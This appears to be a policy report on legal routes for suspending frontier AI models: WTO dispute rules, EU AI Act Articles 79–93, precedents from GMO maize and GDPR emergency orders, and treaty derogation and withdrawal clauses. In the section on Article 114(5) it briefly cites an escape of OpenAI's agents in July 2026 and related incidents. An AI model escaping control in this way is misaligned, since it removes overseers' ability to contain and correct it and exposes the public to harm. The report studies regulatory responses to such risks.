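Scholars are less certain about the EU's rules. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the AI Act's bans on certain uses of AI could conflict with both agreements. Sekine (2024), in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, considers the Act difficult to assess under WTO law because WTO rules are not suited to such a new technology. A law that bans a kind of AI outright is harder to justify than one that allows a model in once it passes a test.

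### What is a ruling worth without an appeal court?

The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since 2019 because the United States blocks the appointment of new members. It did so for the 100th time on 25 September 2026 (McLoone, 2026, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). Panels still hear cases, but the losing government can appeal to the Appellate Body even though it has no members, which lawyers call an "appeal into the void". The panel's ruling then has no binding force, and the winner cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. The United States appealed the 2022 steel rulings in this way.

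The Mail & Guardian reports 25 such appeals, four of them in the past year. Some WTO members have agreed to a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which arbitrators hear appeals and issue binding decisions. It had 61 members in early 2026, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. They include the EU, China and Brazil but not the United States.

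The effect of a ruling on an AI measure would therefore depend on the parties to the case. If China won a case against the EU over the AI Act, the EU could not block the ruling by appealing into the void. In a case between the EU and the United States, either side could block a ruling against it this way. Since 2021, EU law has also allowed the EU to retaliate without the WTO's permission against a country that blocks a case by doing so. A powerful government may threaten tariffs instead of bringing a case.

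The rules still affect what governments do. The WTO reports that in the two years to early 2026, members brought 22 new disputes, accepted panel rulings in five cases without appeal and resolved eight others themselves. Governments also use the WTO's committees to question draft laws before they take effect, as China did with the AI Act. A small state can defend a rule more easily in these meetings if the rule clearly meets the tests, even if no court will ever examine it.

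Repairing the court will probably take years. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) described the reform talks in late October as producing many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. Even a working court would be too slow for an emergency order. The panel in the Russian freight case took about two years. The WTO can also normally tell a government only to end a measure, not to pay for harm already done, so a developer that a foreign government shut out for 18 days would get no compensation from a ruling in its favour.

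## When may an EU member state act before the Union does?

An EU member state that wants to go further or faster than the AI Act must find a provision of EU law that allows it, because its own judges must set aside any national rule that conflicts with EU law. It cannot keep the rule and accept retaliation, as a WTO member that loses a case can. Only a few provisions allow a member state to act, and most of them are poorly suited to dealing with a dangerous frontier model.

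### Why the AI Act leaves little room

The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU replace differing national rules with common ones so that companies can sell in all 27 countries. A developer that meets the Act's requirements in Portugal should not face a second test in Poland. The Act's preamble therefore rules out national restrictions on the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them, an approach known as full harmonisation. A Polish law that extended the duties for systemic-risk models to models trained with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, would almost certainly conflict with the Act.

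The Act allows stricter national rules in a few areas. Article 2(11) lets states give workers more protection when employers use AI (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Poland could stop employers from letting a model decide whom to dismiss, but could not use this clause to keep the model from the public. States may also restrict remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, more tightly than the Act does.

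It is less clear whether a state may regulate training on its own territory. Suppose France required a permit for every training run above 10²⁶ operations. It could argue that the Act does not apply to research and development before a model reaches the market, and that Article 1 describes the rules on general-purpose models only as covering their placing on the market. A developer would answer that the preamble lists development among the things states may not restrict. France probably has the better argument, since a law's articles outrank its preamble, but it would also have to show that the permit did not unjustifiably hinder trade within the EU.

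### Asking the Commission for an exception

Article 114 has two exceptions for stricter national rules. Under the first, Article 114(4), a state may ask to *keep* a rule it already had when the EU adopted the common one. It can rely on grounds such as public security, human health, or protection of the environment or the working environment. It does not need new evidence. In a 2003 case about Danish limits on food additives, the EU's highest court accepted that a state may assess the risk differently from the EU. But the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, when member states had hardly any rules on frontier models to keep.

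Article 114(5) covers *new* rules and is much stricter. The state must have new scientific evidence relating to the protection of the environment or the working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after the EU adopted the common rule. In another 2003 case, which Germany brought over mineral wool, the court held that a state must meet all of these conditions.

A national rule on frontier AI would struggle to meet the conditions in Article 114(5). The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 produced new evidence about computer security, but Article 114(5) leaves out the security and health grounds that Article 114(4) allows. A state could try to argue that AI agents endanger factory staff or that data centres use too much water, but neither argument would justify stopping a model because it can help someone build a weapon.

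The danger is also rarely specific to one country, because people in Lisbon and Helsinki can use the same model over the internet. Estonia could perhaps claim to be unusually exposed to cyberattacks because it runs most of its public services online, but it would still fail the environmental condition.

Even a rule that met every condition would take months to approve. The state must notify the Commission, which then has six months to approve or reject the rule, or up to twelve if the matter is complex and human health is not in danger. The state may not apply the rule until the Commission approves it or misses the deadline, which counts as approval. A state with a specific public-health problem can also ask the Commission under Article 114(8) to consider new measures for the whole EU. The Commission must look at the request immediately but does not have to propose anything.

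### The safeguard clause in the AI Act

Article 114(10) requires EU laws of this kind to include a safeguard clause "in appropriate cases". States may use it only for non-economic reasons, such as public security and health. The treaty would therefore have allowed the EU to give member states the power to restrict frontier models in an emergency, but the clause the EU wrote into Articles 79, 81 and 82 of the AI Act is narrower.

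These articles cover AI *systems*, meaning products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, and not the general-purpose models inside them. The procedure starts with a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If it has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The later steps, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79* and the European Commission's *Article 81* set them out, run as follows:

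| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| The authority finds a breach and orders the company to correct it | Within 15 working days at most | Same |
| If the company fails to do so, the authority restricts, withdraws or recalls the system in its own country | Provisional measure | Same |
| The authority notifies the Commission and the other states | Without undue delay | Same |
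| Other national authorities or the Commission can object | Within 3 months of the notification | Within 30 days |
| If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other states must act too | After 3 months | After 30 days |
| If there is an objection, the Commission consults the state and the company, then decides | Within 6 months of the notification | Within 60 days |
| All states restrict the system, or the first state withdraws its measure | After the decision | After the decision |

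The state can act without permission, and its measure stays in force while the Commission considers it. One country can therefore keep a product off its market for about six months even if the Commission eventually disagrees. Article 81 also sets no consequence for a late decision, whereas under Article 114 a national measure is deemed approved if the Commission does not decide in time.

The main limit is that the authority must find a breach of the Act, and a dangerous system may not break any rule that already applies. The detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for recruitment and credit scoring, apply only from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Until then, the breaches that a national authority can act on are mostly prohibited practices, such as manipulating people in ways that cause serious harm,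 and transparency failures, such as not telling users that they are talking to a chatbot.

Article 82 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A national authority can order the company to remove the danger and must immediately inform the Commission, which decides whether the order is justified. The Commission has no deadline for that decision. The rules that define high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027, so a state probably cannot use Article 82 before then.

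It is unclear whether any state has used Article 79. The article has applied only since 2 August 2026 and requires a state to notify other governments, not the public. Some states were also late in setting up the authorities that would use it, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). If a state had notified an ordinary breach on the first day and another had objected, the Commission would still have until early February 2027 to decide.

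### Who supervises a frontier model?

That regulation, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left Articles 79, 81 and 82 unchanged but rewrote Article 75, which divides supervision between the Commission and the member states. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, including leading chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. National authorities still supervise some exceptions, such as systems that help run critical infrastructure and AI in regulated products.

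The AI Office is also exclusively responsible for AI built into very large online platforms. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A Dutch authority could use the faster version of Article 79 against a small app that does this, but not against xAI's chatbot Grok as part of the social network X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that Grok's images led the Commission to open an investigation under a different law in January.

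Article 88 gives the Commission sole power to supervise and enforce the rules on the models themselves. It can demand documents from a provider under Article 91. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model under Article 92, using its own staff or independent experts. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can test models before release. This is doubtful for a model the developer has never offered in Europe, because the Act excludes development before a model is offered there.

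Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a provider that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can require measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article does not repeat this condition for a restriction or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission could therefore arguably restrict a model before finishing its tests, though a court would probably expect strong evidence for such a severe step.

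Under Article 90, the Commission's scientific panel can send it a formal alert if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. After an alert, the Commission may use its powers but does not have to. Before acting, it must inform the European AI Board, on which every member state has a seat.

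Member states can ask the Commission to act but cannot make it do so. If a national authority suspects that a system under the AI Office's control breaks the rules, it can send the Office a reasoned request under Article 75(2a). The Office must reply within four months, either confirming that it will use its powers or explaining why it will not. An authority can also ask for action on a model under Article 88(2), which sets no deadline for a reply.

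There are good reasons to put one body in charge. Few national authorities could test a frontier model well, and 27 separate orders could leave a company with conflicting demands. But if the Commission hesitates, for instance because it fears American tariffs, the AI Act gives no member state the power to step in. The Commission may also lack the capacity to act, since the amended Act entitles the AI Office to adequate resources but makes this subject to the EU's normal budget procedure.

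### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is more likely because the 29th was a Saturday.

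The Commission sent one set of requests about safety, asking providers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. It did not name the companies, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks.

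According to Mätzler, the documents were titled "Simple request for information". A company may decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91 requires an answer if the request is about a model. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined, according to Mondaq.

The Commission's language sharpened after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

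Regnier also described the AI Act as "fully enforced", which was an exaggeration because the high-risk rules were still more than a year from taking effect. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission was still building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI but would not discuss which versions of their models were available in the EU.

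etailment describes the requests as a possible first step towards an investigation and reports no order to restrict a model. The Commission has been willing to punish large American companies under other laws, and in July it fined Google a total of €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act, its competition law for large platforms. But that kind of case takes months or years, so it says little about whether the Commission could stop a dangerous model within days.

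### The national-security exclusion

A member state can act without EU approval if the matter falls under national security. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state alone. Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves their powers in this area unaffected and exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

A government cannot avoid EU law just by citing national security. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's highest court considered British rules that required telecoms companies to pass data to the security agencies. The EU directive on privacy in communications excluded state security, but the court held that the directive still applied because the rules imposed duties on private companies. By the same reasoning, a government may freely ban a model from its own ministries, but an order that a company suspend the model for everyone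 might fall under the AI Act.

The government could point to a phrase in Article 2(3), absent from the older directive, that protects national powers whatever type of entity a state entrusts with security tasks. The phrase may not help, because a developer that a minister orders to suspend its model is hardly carrying out such a task. The government would also have to show a sufficiently serious threat. In another judgment on the same day, the court described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its people, such as terrorism. A model could meet that test if it was helping attackers shut down the power grid, but probably not if it made ordinary fraud easier.

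Article 2(3) also preserves only the powers a government already has. A minister who wants to suspend a model needs a national law that authorises the suspension, and a state without such a law would have to pass one first.

### Suspending a model on a Monday

Suppose that on Monday 1 February 2027 the Dutch government learns that criminals are using a new Californian model to break into hospital computers. The developer offers the model through its own chatbot, and the responsible minister wants the model off the Dutch market that day.

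The AI Act refers the minister to the European Commission. The Dutch authority can send its request on Monday morning, and the Commission can ask the developer to restrict the model under Article 93. The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, which would run until 15 February, but in an urgent case it can act first and hear the company afterwards. It doesn't have to act that quickly. The AI Office has until 1 June to tell the Dutch whether it will act against the chatbot, and there is no such deadline for the model. If the Commission restricts the model, the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

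The authority has more power if the criminals are using a coding assistant that a Dutch company built on the same model. Because it supervises that company, it can use Article 79. But helping hackers is not a prohibited practice, so the authority has no breach to act on unless the assistant breaks another rule already in force. Even a successful order would remove only the assistant and leave the model available elsewhere.

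The result would be different if the Dutch product made sexual images of real people without their consent. The authority could order the company to fix it by Friday and ban it in the Netherlands the following Monday, 8 February. If it gave notice of the ban that day, other states would have until 10 March to object and the Commission until 9 April to decide.

A member state can sometimes act faster under data-protection law. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The Italian authority could act alone because OpenAI had no EU establishment at the time. If a developer has its European base in Ireland, the Irish authority leads, but another country's authority can still take urgent measures in its territory for up to three months. The danger would have to concern personal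 data, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, can take over the final decision.

The remaining ground for acting alone is national security. If Dutch law gives the minister the power, he can order the suspension on Monday without approval from anyone abroad. The developer could ask a Dutch judge to stop the order within days. The Commission could take the Netherlands to the EU's highest court, which can suspend a national measure while it considers the case. The government's defence would be reasonable if patients' lives were at risk in several hospitals, but weak if the attackers had only stolen billing records.

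An application under Article 114(5) would not help here. Even if the Commission stayed silent, approval would not come before 1 August, and the attacks do not concern the environment. On Monday, the minister can safely ban the model from government computers, warn the hospitals and send the evidence to Brussels. To suspend it nationwide, the minister would have to rely on the national-security exclusion and defend that choice in court.

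## What happened when European states used safeguard clauses?

The AI Act's safeguard clause is too new to have a record, but European states have used similar clauses for decades. In 1999 Austria banned a genetically modified maize, and it kept the ban on planting despite four scientific opinions that found no grounds for it. Emergency orders under data-protection law have moved much faster. A Norwegian order against Meta, the owner of Facebook, led to a Europe-wide ban within four months, while a German order against the company lapsed after three months.

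### Austria's ban on MON 810

MON 810 is a maize developed by the American company Monsanto, with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to the corn borer, a caterpillar that eats maize. The European Commission approved it in April 1998 for import, processing and planting. A safeguard clause in EU law let a member state provisionally restrict an approved crop if new information gave it detailed grounds to think that the crop endangered health or the environment. Under the 2001 version of the clause, the EU then had 60 days to decide whether the restriction could remain.

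Austria notified its ban on 2 June 1999, and the EU was still arguing about it ten years later, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the provisional prohibition of the use* (2009). An EU scientific committee concluded in 2001 that Austria had supplied no relevant new evidence. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which took over the committee's work, rejected Austria's case in 2004, 2006 and 2008, the last time after reviewing a new Austrian submission on local farming and ecology.

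Before the Commission could order Austria to lift the ban, it had to put a proposal to the Council of the EU. National ministers there could block the proposal with a qualified majority, which at the time meant nearly three-quarters of the weighted votes. On 24 June 2005 they rejected all eight proposals to end bans in Austria, France, Germany, Greece and Luxembourg. This was the first time a qualified majority had opposed the Commission on genetically modified crops, according to the European Commission's *GMOs* (2005).

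A Council of the European Union document lists three more such defeats, in December 2006, February 2007 and March 2009. In the last one, 282 of 345 votes went against the Commission (FoodNavigator, *New no-vote over lifting GM crop bans*, 2009), and only the United Kingdom, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden supported it (Financial Times, *Europe ban on modified maize upheld*, 2009). The votes that day protected a Hungarian ban from 2005.

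Austria lost only once, over imports and processing of the maize. In 2007 the Commission asked it to allow both, but did not ask it to allow planting. Ministers reached no qualified majority for or against the request, which left the Commission free to decide. In May 2008 the Commission gave Austria 20 days to end the ban on imports and processing, and Austria complied. EFSA had found no grounds for this ban or the one on planting, so the different outcomes are explained by the ministers' votes.

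The ministers gave a scientific reason for their resistance in December 2006, saying that EU risk assessments should take more account of regional differences in farming and ecology. This was a reasonable criticism, but EFSA examined Austria's regional evidence in 2008 and still found no specific risk there. Other governments introduced bans despite this finding. By September 2011, France and six other countries were banning MON 810, according to Greenpeace (2011), which supported the bans.

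### What the EU's highest court required

France suspended the use of MON 810 maize seed in December 2007 and banned planting in February 2008. Members of its expert committee had complained publicly that the committee's chairman overstated their doubts about the maize. Monsanto and French seed companies sued, and the dispute led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Monsanto and Others* (2011).

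On 12 February 2008 France told the Commission that the ban was an emergency measure, but eight days later it notified an amended version as an ordinary safeguard measure. The court held that the ordinary clause no longer applied, because Monsanto had moved the maize to a newer approval system. France could rely only on that system's emergency clause, which was harder to satisfy.

To use the emergency clause, a state must show urgency and a "clear and serious risk", based on new and reliable scientific data. A "purely hypothetical" danger is not enough. The state must also tell the Commission that emergency measures are needed, and notify it of any national measure no later than when the measure is adopted. By the French government's own dates, it reported the December suspension two months late, just as the suspension was expiring.

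After the EU Court of Justice's ruling, France's environment minister said that her concerns had not changed and that she would issue a new safeguard measure if necessary (French Ministry of Ecology, *Arrêt de la Cour de Justice de l'Union Européenne sur la clause*, 2011). France's highest administrative court annulled the ban on planting the maize that November. The government issued a second ban in March 2012, which the court annulled in August 2013, and a third in March 2014. Both annulments came after the year's sowing, and both new bans came before or during the next one, so farmers still could not plant the maize.

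Italy followed the procedure more carefully. In April 2013 it asked the Commission for an EU-wide ban and sent studies from two national research institutes. The Commission replied in May that it saw no urgency. Italy banned planting the maize anyway in July, and in September EFSA found nothing in the studies to justify emergency measures. Giorgio Fidenato and others planted it in 2014 and soon faced prosecution (Court of Justice of the European Union press release, 2017).

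In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a state may impose an emergency ban on an approved crop if the Commission declines to act, and may keep or renew the ban until the EU adopts a decision on it. But the precautionary principle alone cannot justify such a ban. National judges must therefore check whether the state has shown a clear and serious risk, even if the EU has not yet adopted a decision.

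The Commission had helped to create the problem. It should have put the Italian ban to a committee of national representatives within ten working days to have it extended, changed or ended, but it only informed the committee and proposed no decision. *Emergency Measures Against GMOs*, a commentary on the case, describes the judgment as confirming the EU's wish to keep full control over such crops, though in practice the Commission's inaction left much of that control with Italy.

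### The WTO ruling

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export genetically modified crops, complained to the WTO in May 2003. They challenged both delays in EU approvals and bans in six states, which the National Agricultural Law Center lists as Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg. Telos' *GMO's, WTO and the EU* counts nine national measures.

The panel ruled against all nine bans in September 2006 because none rested on a proper risk assessment, according to a WTO summary (2006). The EU had relied on the WTO's rule for provisional measures, but the panel found enough evidence to assess the risks (InforMEA, *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, 2006). EU scientists had already assessed these products. The Commission was defending the bans at the WTO while trying to end them within the EU.

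The EU did not appeal, but less than three months later its ministers voted to protect Austria's ban again. The ruling may partly explain why the Commission then concentrated on Austria's import ban, the part that mattered most to foreign exporters. Canada settled its complaint in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in return for regular talks. The US Trade Representative's web page *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* lists the US complaint as pending.

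### From a safeguard clause to an opt-out

In 2015 the EU stopped requiring governments to prove that an approved crop was dangerous before they could ban planting it. Under Directive 2015/412, a state can ask a company with a pending application to leave that state's territory out of the approval for planting. If the company refuses, the state can ban planting on grounds such as land use, farm policy or social and economic effects. The state must show that the ban is proportionate and does not discriminate, and its reasons must not contradict the EU's environmental risk assessment.

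For crops that the EU had already approved, governments had until 3 October 2015 to make the same request. Seventeen states and four regions did so for MON 810 maize. Monsanto did not object, and the Commission changed the approval in March 2016. By then Austria's provisional ban was almost 17 years old. Spain and Portugal continued to grow the maize.

The directive suggests that governments had been using the safeguard clause for a purpose it did not suit. Many opposed these crops partly because of public opinion and the interests of organic farmers, but they could invoke the clause only with evidence of risk, so they presented their objections as science. The directive's opt-out let them lawfully refuse the crops without claiming that EFSA had missed a danger. It covers only planting, so states must still admit approved food and animal feed.

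### The GDPR's urgency procedure

Article 66 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a national authority to issue a three-month order without waiting for the lead authority (Ireland's, in Meta's case). The authority may do this only in exceptional circumstances, when people's rights need urgent protection. It must give its reasons to the other authorities concerned, the Commission, and the European Data Protection Board.

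If the authority thinks a final measure is urgently needed, it can ask the Board for a binding decision. The Board then decides by simple majority within two weeks of receiving a complete file. If nobody adopts a final measure in time, the provisional one lapses, whereas the maize bans stayed in force until someone ended them.

Hamburg's authority tried this in May 2021, when it banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes. In July the Board declined to order final measures, finding that Hamburg had shown neither a breach nor sufficient urgency. It asked the Irish authority to investigate further, and the German ban expired.

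Norway had a much stronger case against Meta. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA), which also includes the EU, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The dispute concerned behavioural advertising, which Meta targets by tracking what people do online. The Irish authority had already found, on the Board's instructions, that Meta could not justify this tracking by its contract with users. On 4 July 2023 the EU's highest court also rejected Meta's other main argument, that it had a legitimate interest in tracking people without their consent.

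Ten days later the Norwegian authority banned Meta from relying on either argument in Norway. The ban applied for three months from 4 August, with a fine of one million kroner (about $100,000) for each day Meta did not comply. Meta asked an Oslo court to suspend the order and lost in September. At Norway's request, the Board decided on 27 October that the ban should cover the whole EEA, and the Irish authority adopted it on 10 November. Meta could still track users who consented, and by then it had announced that Europeans could either accept the tracking or pay for a version without advertisements.

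### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT under Article 58, its ordinary power to limit how a company handles personal data. There was no lead authority to bypass, so it did not need Article 66. On 20 March 2023, a fault had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The authority could point to this fault, and in its order of 30 March it also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages.

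On 11 April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do to resume service. The company had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and ask users to confirm their age. Most deadlines fell at the end of April, with later ones for a full age-verification system. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April.

In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI, mainly for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and failing to inform people properly, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026.

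ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the judge ruled only on jurisdiction, without examining whether OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had taken over responsibility for European users in February 2024, nine months before the Italian authority decided the case. The judgment concerned the fine, not the 2023 order, which had already achieved its purpose. An authority may therefore have the power to act in an emergency but later lose in court because the company has transferred responsibility for its users to a subsidiary in another country.

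Italy used the same ordinary power against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 January 2025. Two days earlier, the authority had asked what personal data DeepSeek's chatbot collected and where the data were stored. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority considered the answer wholly inadequate, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data immediately and opened an investigation. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

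DeepSeek had also published the weights of its leading model, so an Italian company could still run it without sending data to China. The order therefore dealt with the privacy problem the authority had identified, but it could not have withdrawn the model from Italy.

### Why some measures lasted and others failed

| Measure | Legal basis | State of the evidence | Main reviewer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
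| Austria, MON 810, 1999 | Safeguard clause | Four adverse EU opinions | National ministers | Import ban ended in 2008; planting ban lasted until the opt-out |
| France, MON 810, 2007–08 | Safeguard clause, which no longer applied | Disputed by its own experts | EU and French courts | Annulled in 2011, then renewed |
| Italy, MON 810, 2013 | Emergency clause | EFSA found nothing new | No EU decision | Lasted until the opt-out |
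| Hamburg, Facebook, 2021 | GDPR Article 66 | Breach and urgency not shown | Data Protection Board | Lapsed after three months |
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | GDPR Article 58 | Known data leak | Italian authority itself | Lifted after four weeks, on conditions |
| Norway, Meta, 2023 | GDPR Article 66 | Earlier rulings against Meta | Oslo court, then the Board | Extended to the whole EEA |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | GDPR Article 58 | Company declined to answer properly | Italian authority itself | No end date |

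Specialfist reviewers and judges gave evidence much more weight than ministers did. Hamburg and Norway used the same clause against the same company, and the Board supported Norway, which could point to an established breach. Ministers answered to voters who disliked genetically modified food, and a government that protected Austria's ban could hope for similar support for its own.

Time limits mattered almost as much, because they determined who gained from delay. Austria could wait because its ban continued until the EU ended it, whereas Norway would lose its ban unless it got a decision from the Board before November. A three-month limit makes a state prepare its case quickly, but it can also end a justified measure if the reviewers are slow. The maize clause had the opposite weakness, because a ban stayed in force when the EU missed its 60-day deadline.

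Each company's interests also affected the result. OpenAI wanted its Italian customers back and could meet the conditions within weeks. DeepSeek had little to lose in Italy and denied that the authority had any power over it.

### How far this applies to a frontier model

The strict test in *Monsanto* and *Fidenato* should not automatically apply to AI. One reason the court gave in *Fidenato* for the higher standard was that the EU had already examined and approved the crop. The EU does not approve frontier models before sale, so a government that suspends one is not contradicting an earlier finding that the model is safe. It would be reasonable to accept weaker evidence for the first few weeks of a suspension and require stronger evidence for an extension.

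The government might still have trouble finding any evidence. Monsanto had to submit a full file on its maize, and EFSA published its opinions, so Austria's scientists could dispute both. With a frontier model, the developer holds most of the test results. A safeguard clause for AI would work better if it required the developer to hand over these results as soon as a state invoked it.

A state using the AI Act's safeguard procedure would also lack the political protection Austria had, because the Commission decides disputes about national measures without a vote by ministers. A government with weak evidence and many allies would therefore do worse than Austria did. A government with strong evidence would not have to win over other governments, but it would depend heavily on the Commission's willingness to act.

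A greater difficulty is that these procedures can be too slow for AI. Farmers sow maize once a year, so even a slow procedure can finish before the next planting. Norway's order took three weeks to come into force, which was acceptable for an advertising practice that had gone on for years. But an AI agent breaking into hospital computers can do its damage in hours. The Italian orders are a better model for such cases because the authority imposed them immediately and worked out the conditions afterwards.

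Those conditions may be harder to write for a dangerous model. OpenAI knew how to add a privacy notice and an age check, but if testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer might not know how to reliably remove that ability, and officials might not know what proof to accept. A suspension could then last much longer than four weeks, and the authority would need a way to review it regularly.

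Austria's planting ban gave it most of the protection it wanted by keeping the maize out of its fields. A national ban on an AI model keeps law-abiding residents from using it, but does not stop an attacker abroad from using it against them. An opt-out like the one for crops would therefore suit disagreements about local use, such as whether schools or courts should rely on a model, but would do little about dangers that cross borders.

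## How should a treaty on AI let a state go further, suspend its duties or leave?

Austria and Norway had to use clauses that EU lawmakers had written for maize and personal data. Governments negotiating a treaty on frontier models could write their own. They would need some clauses that let a party be stricter than the treaty requires, and others that let it suspend its duties for a time or leave altogether. Setting a lower limit on training than the treaty does rarely endangers other countries, but abandoning the limit may endanger every other party.

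### Stricter national rules

The best-known model for letting a state go further is Article 2(11) of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that thin the ozone layer. It allows parties to take "more stringent measures than those required" by the main control articles. A country that had promised to halve its use of these chemicals could therefore stop using them entirely, without asking the other parties. Article 22 of the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* similarly preserves each party's freedom to grant "a wider measure of protection".

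A clause that lets a state go further removes objections only under the treaty that contains it. A government that banned untested models would still have to satisfy WTO rules. Poland also could not rely on Article 22 of the convention to add to the AI Act, because Article 27 requires EU members to apply EU rules among themselves.

It is also not always clear whether a national measure is stricter than the treaty. Suppose a treaty required safety tests and also guaranteed other parties access to tested models. The US order that shut foreigners out of Fable 5 in June would have gone further than the treaty on safety but breached the guarantee of access. Drafters can avoid such disputes by listing which duties are only minimums.

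Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposes banning models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and regulating those above 10²¹. Article XI of the draft also lets parties regulate smaller models and use criteria other than computation, such as dangerous capabilities. This is sensible because a country could then restrict a model that fell below the treaty's thresholds but was unusually good at designing pathogens.

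### Suspending duties in an emergency

Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, is the standard model for a derogation, or temporary suspension of treaty duties. A government may suspend some of its duties in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", once it has officially proclaimed the emergency. It may go only as far as the situation strictly requires, and it may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or religion. It may never suspend certain duties, including the ban on torture. The government must immediately tell the other parties which duties it has suspended and why, and must notify them again when the suspension ends.

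During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than a dozen governments gave notice that they were suspending duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, mostly to restrict movement and gatherings. Article 4, which allows such suspensions, sets no time limit on them and doesn't require an outside body to approve them. Egypt, which joined the covenant in 1982, kept a state of emergency in force until 2012.

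A similar clause would suit some duties in an AI treaty better than others. A government facing a severe cyberattack might reasonably postpone an inspection or an incident report and complete it afterwards. But if it suspended a limit on training to build a stronger defensive model, the model would still exist when the emergency ended. The limit on training should therefore be one of the duties that no party may suspend on its own.

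The Council of Europe's convention has no derogation clause. Instead, it excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government can rely on these exclusions permanently without notifying anyone, so other parties learn less than they would from a derogation.

### Withdrawal for extraordinary events

Arms-control treaties commonly let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. Article X of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice must describe the events, but the departing state decides for itself whether they are serious enough.

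North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice in June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American hostility and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. It claimed that only one day of its notice period remained. Many parties, including the United States, do not recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and Security Council sanctions have not made it give up its programme. An AI treaty could at least close this gap in the notice rule by providing that a suspended notice lapses, so that a party that later decides to leave must serve the full notice period.

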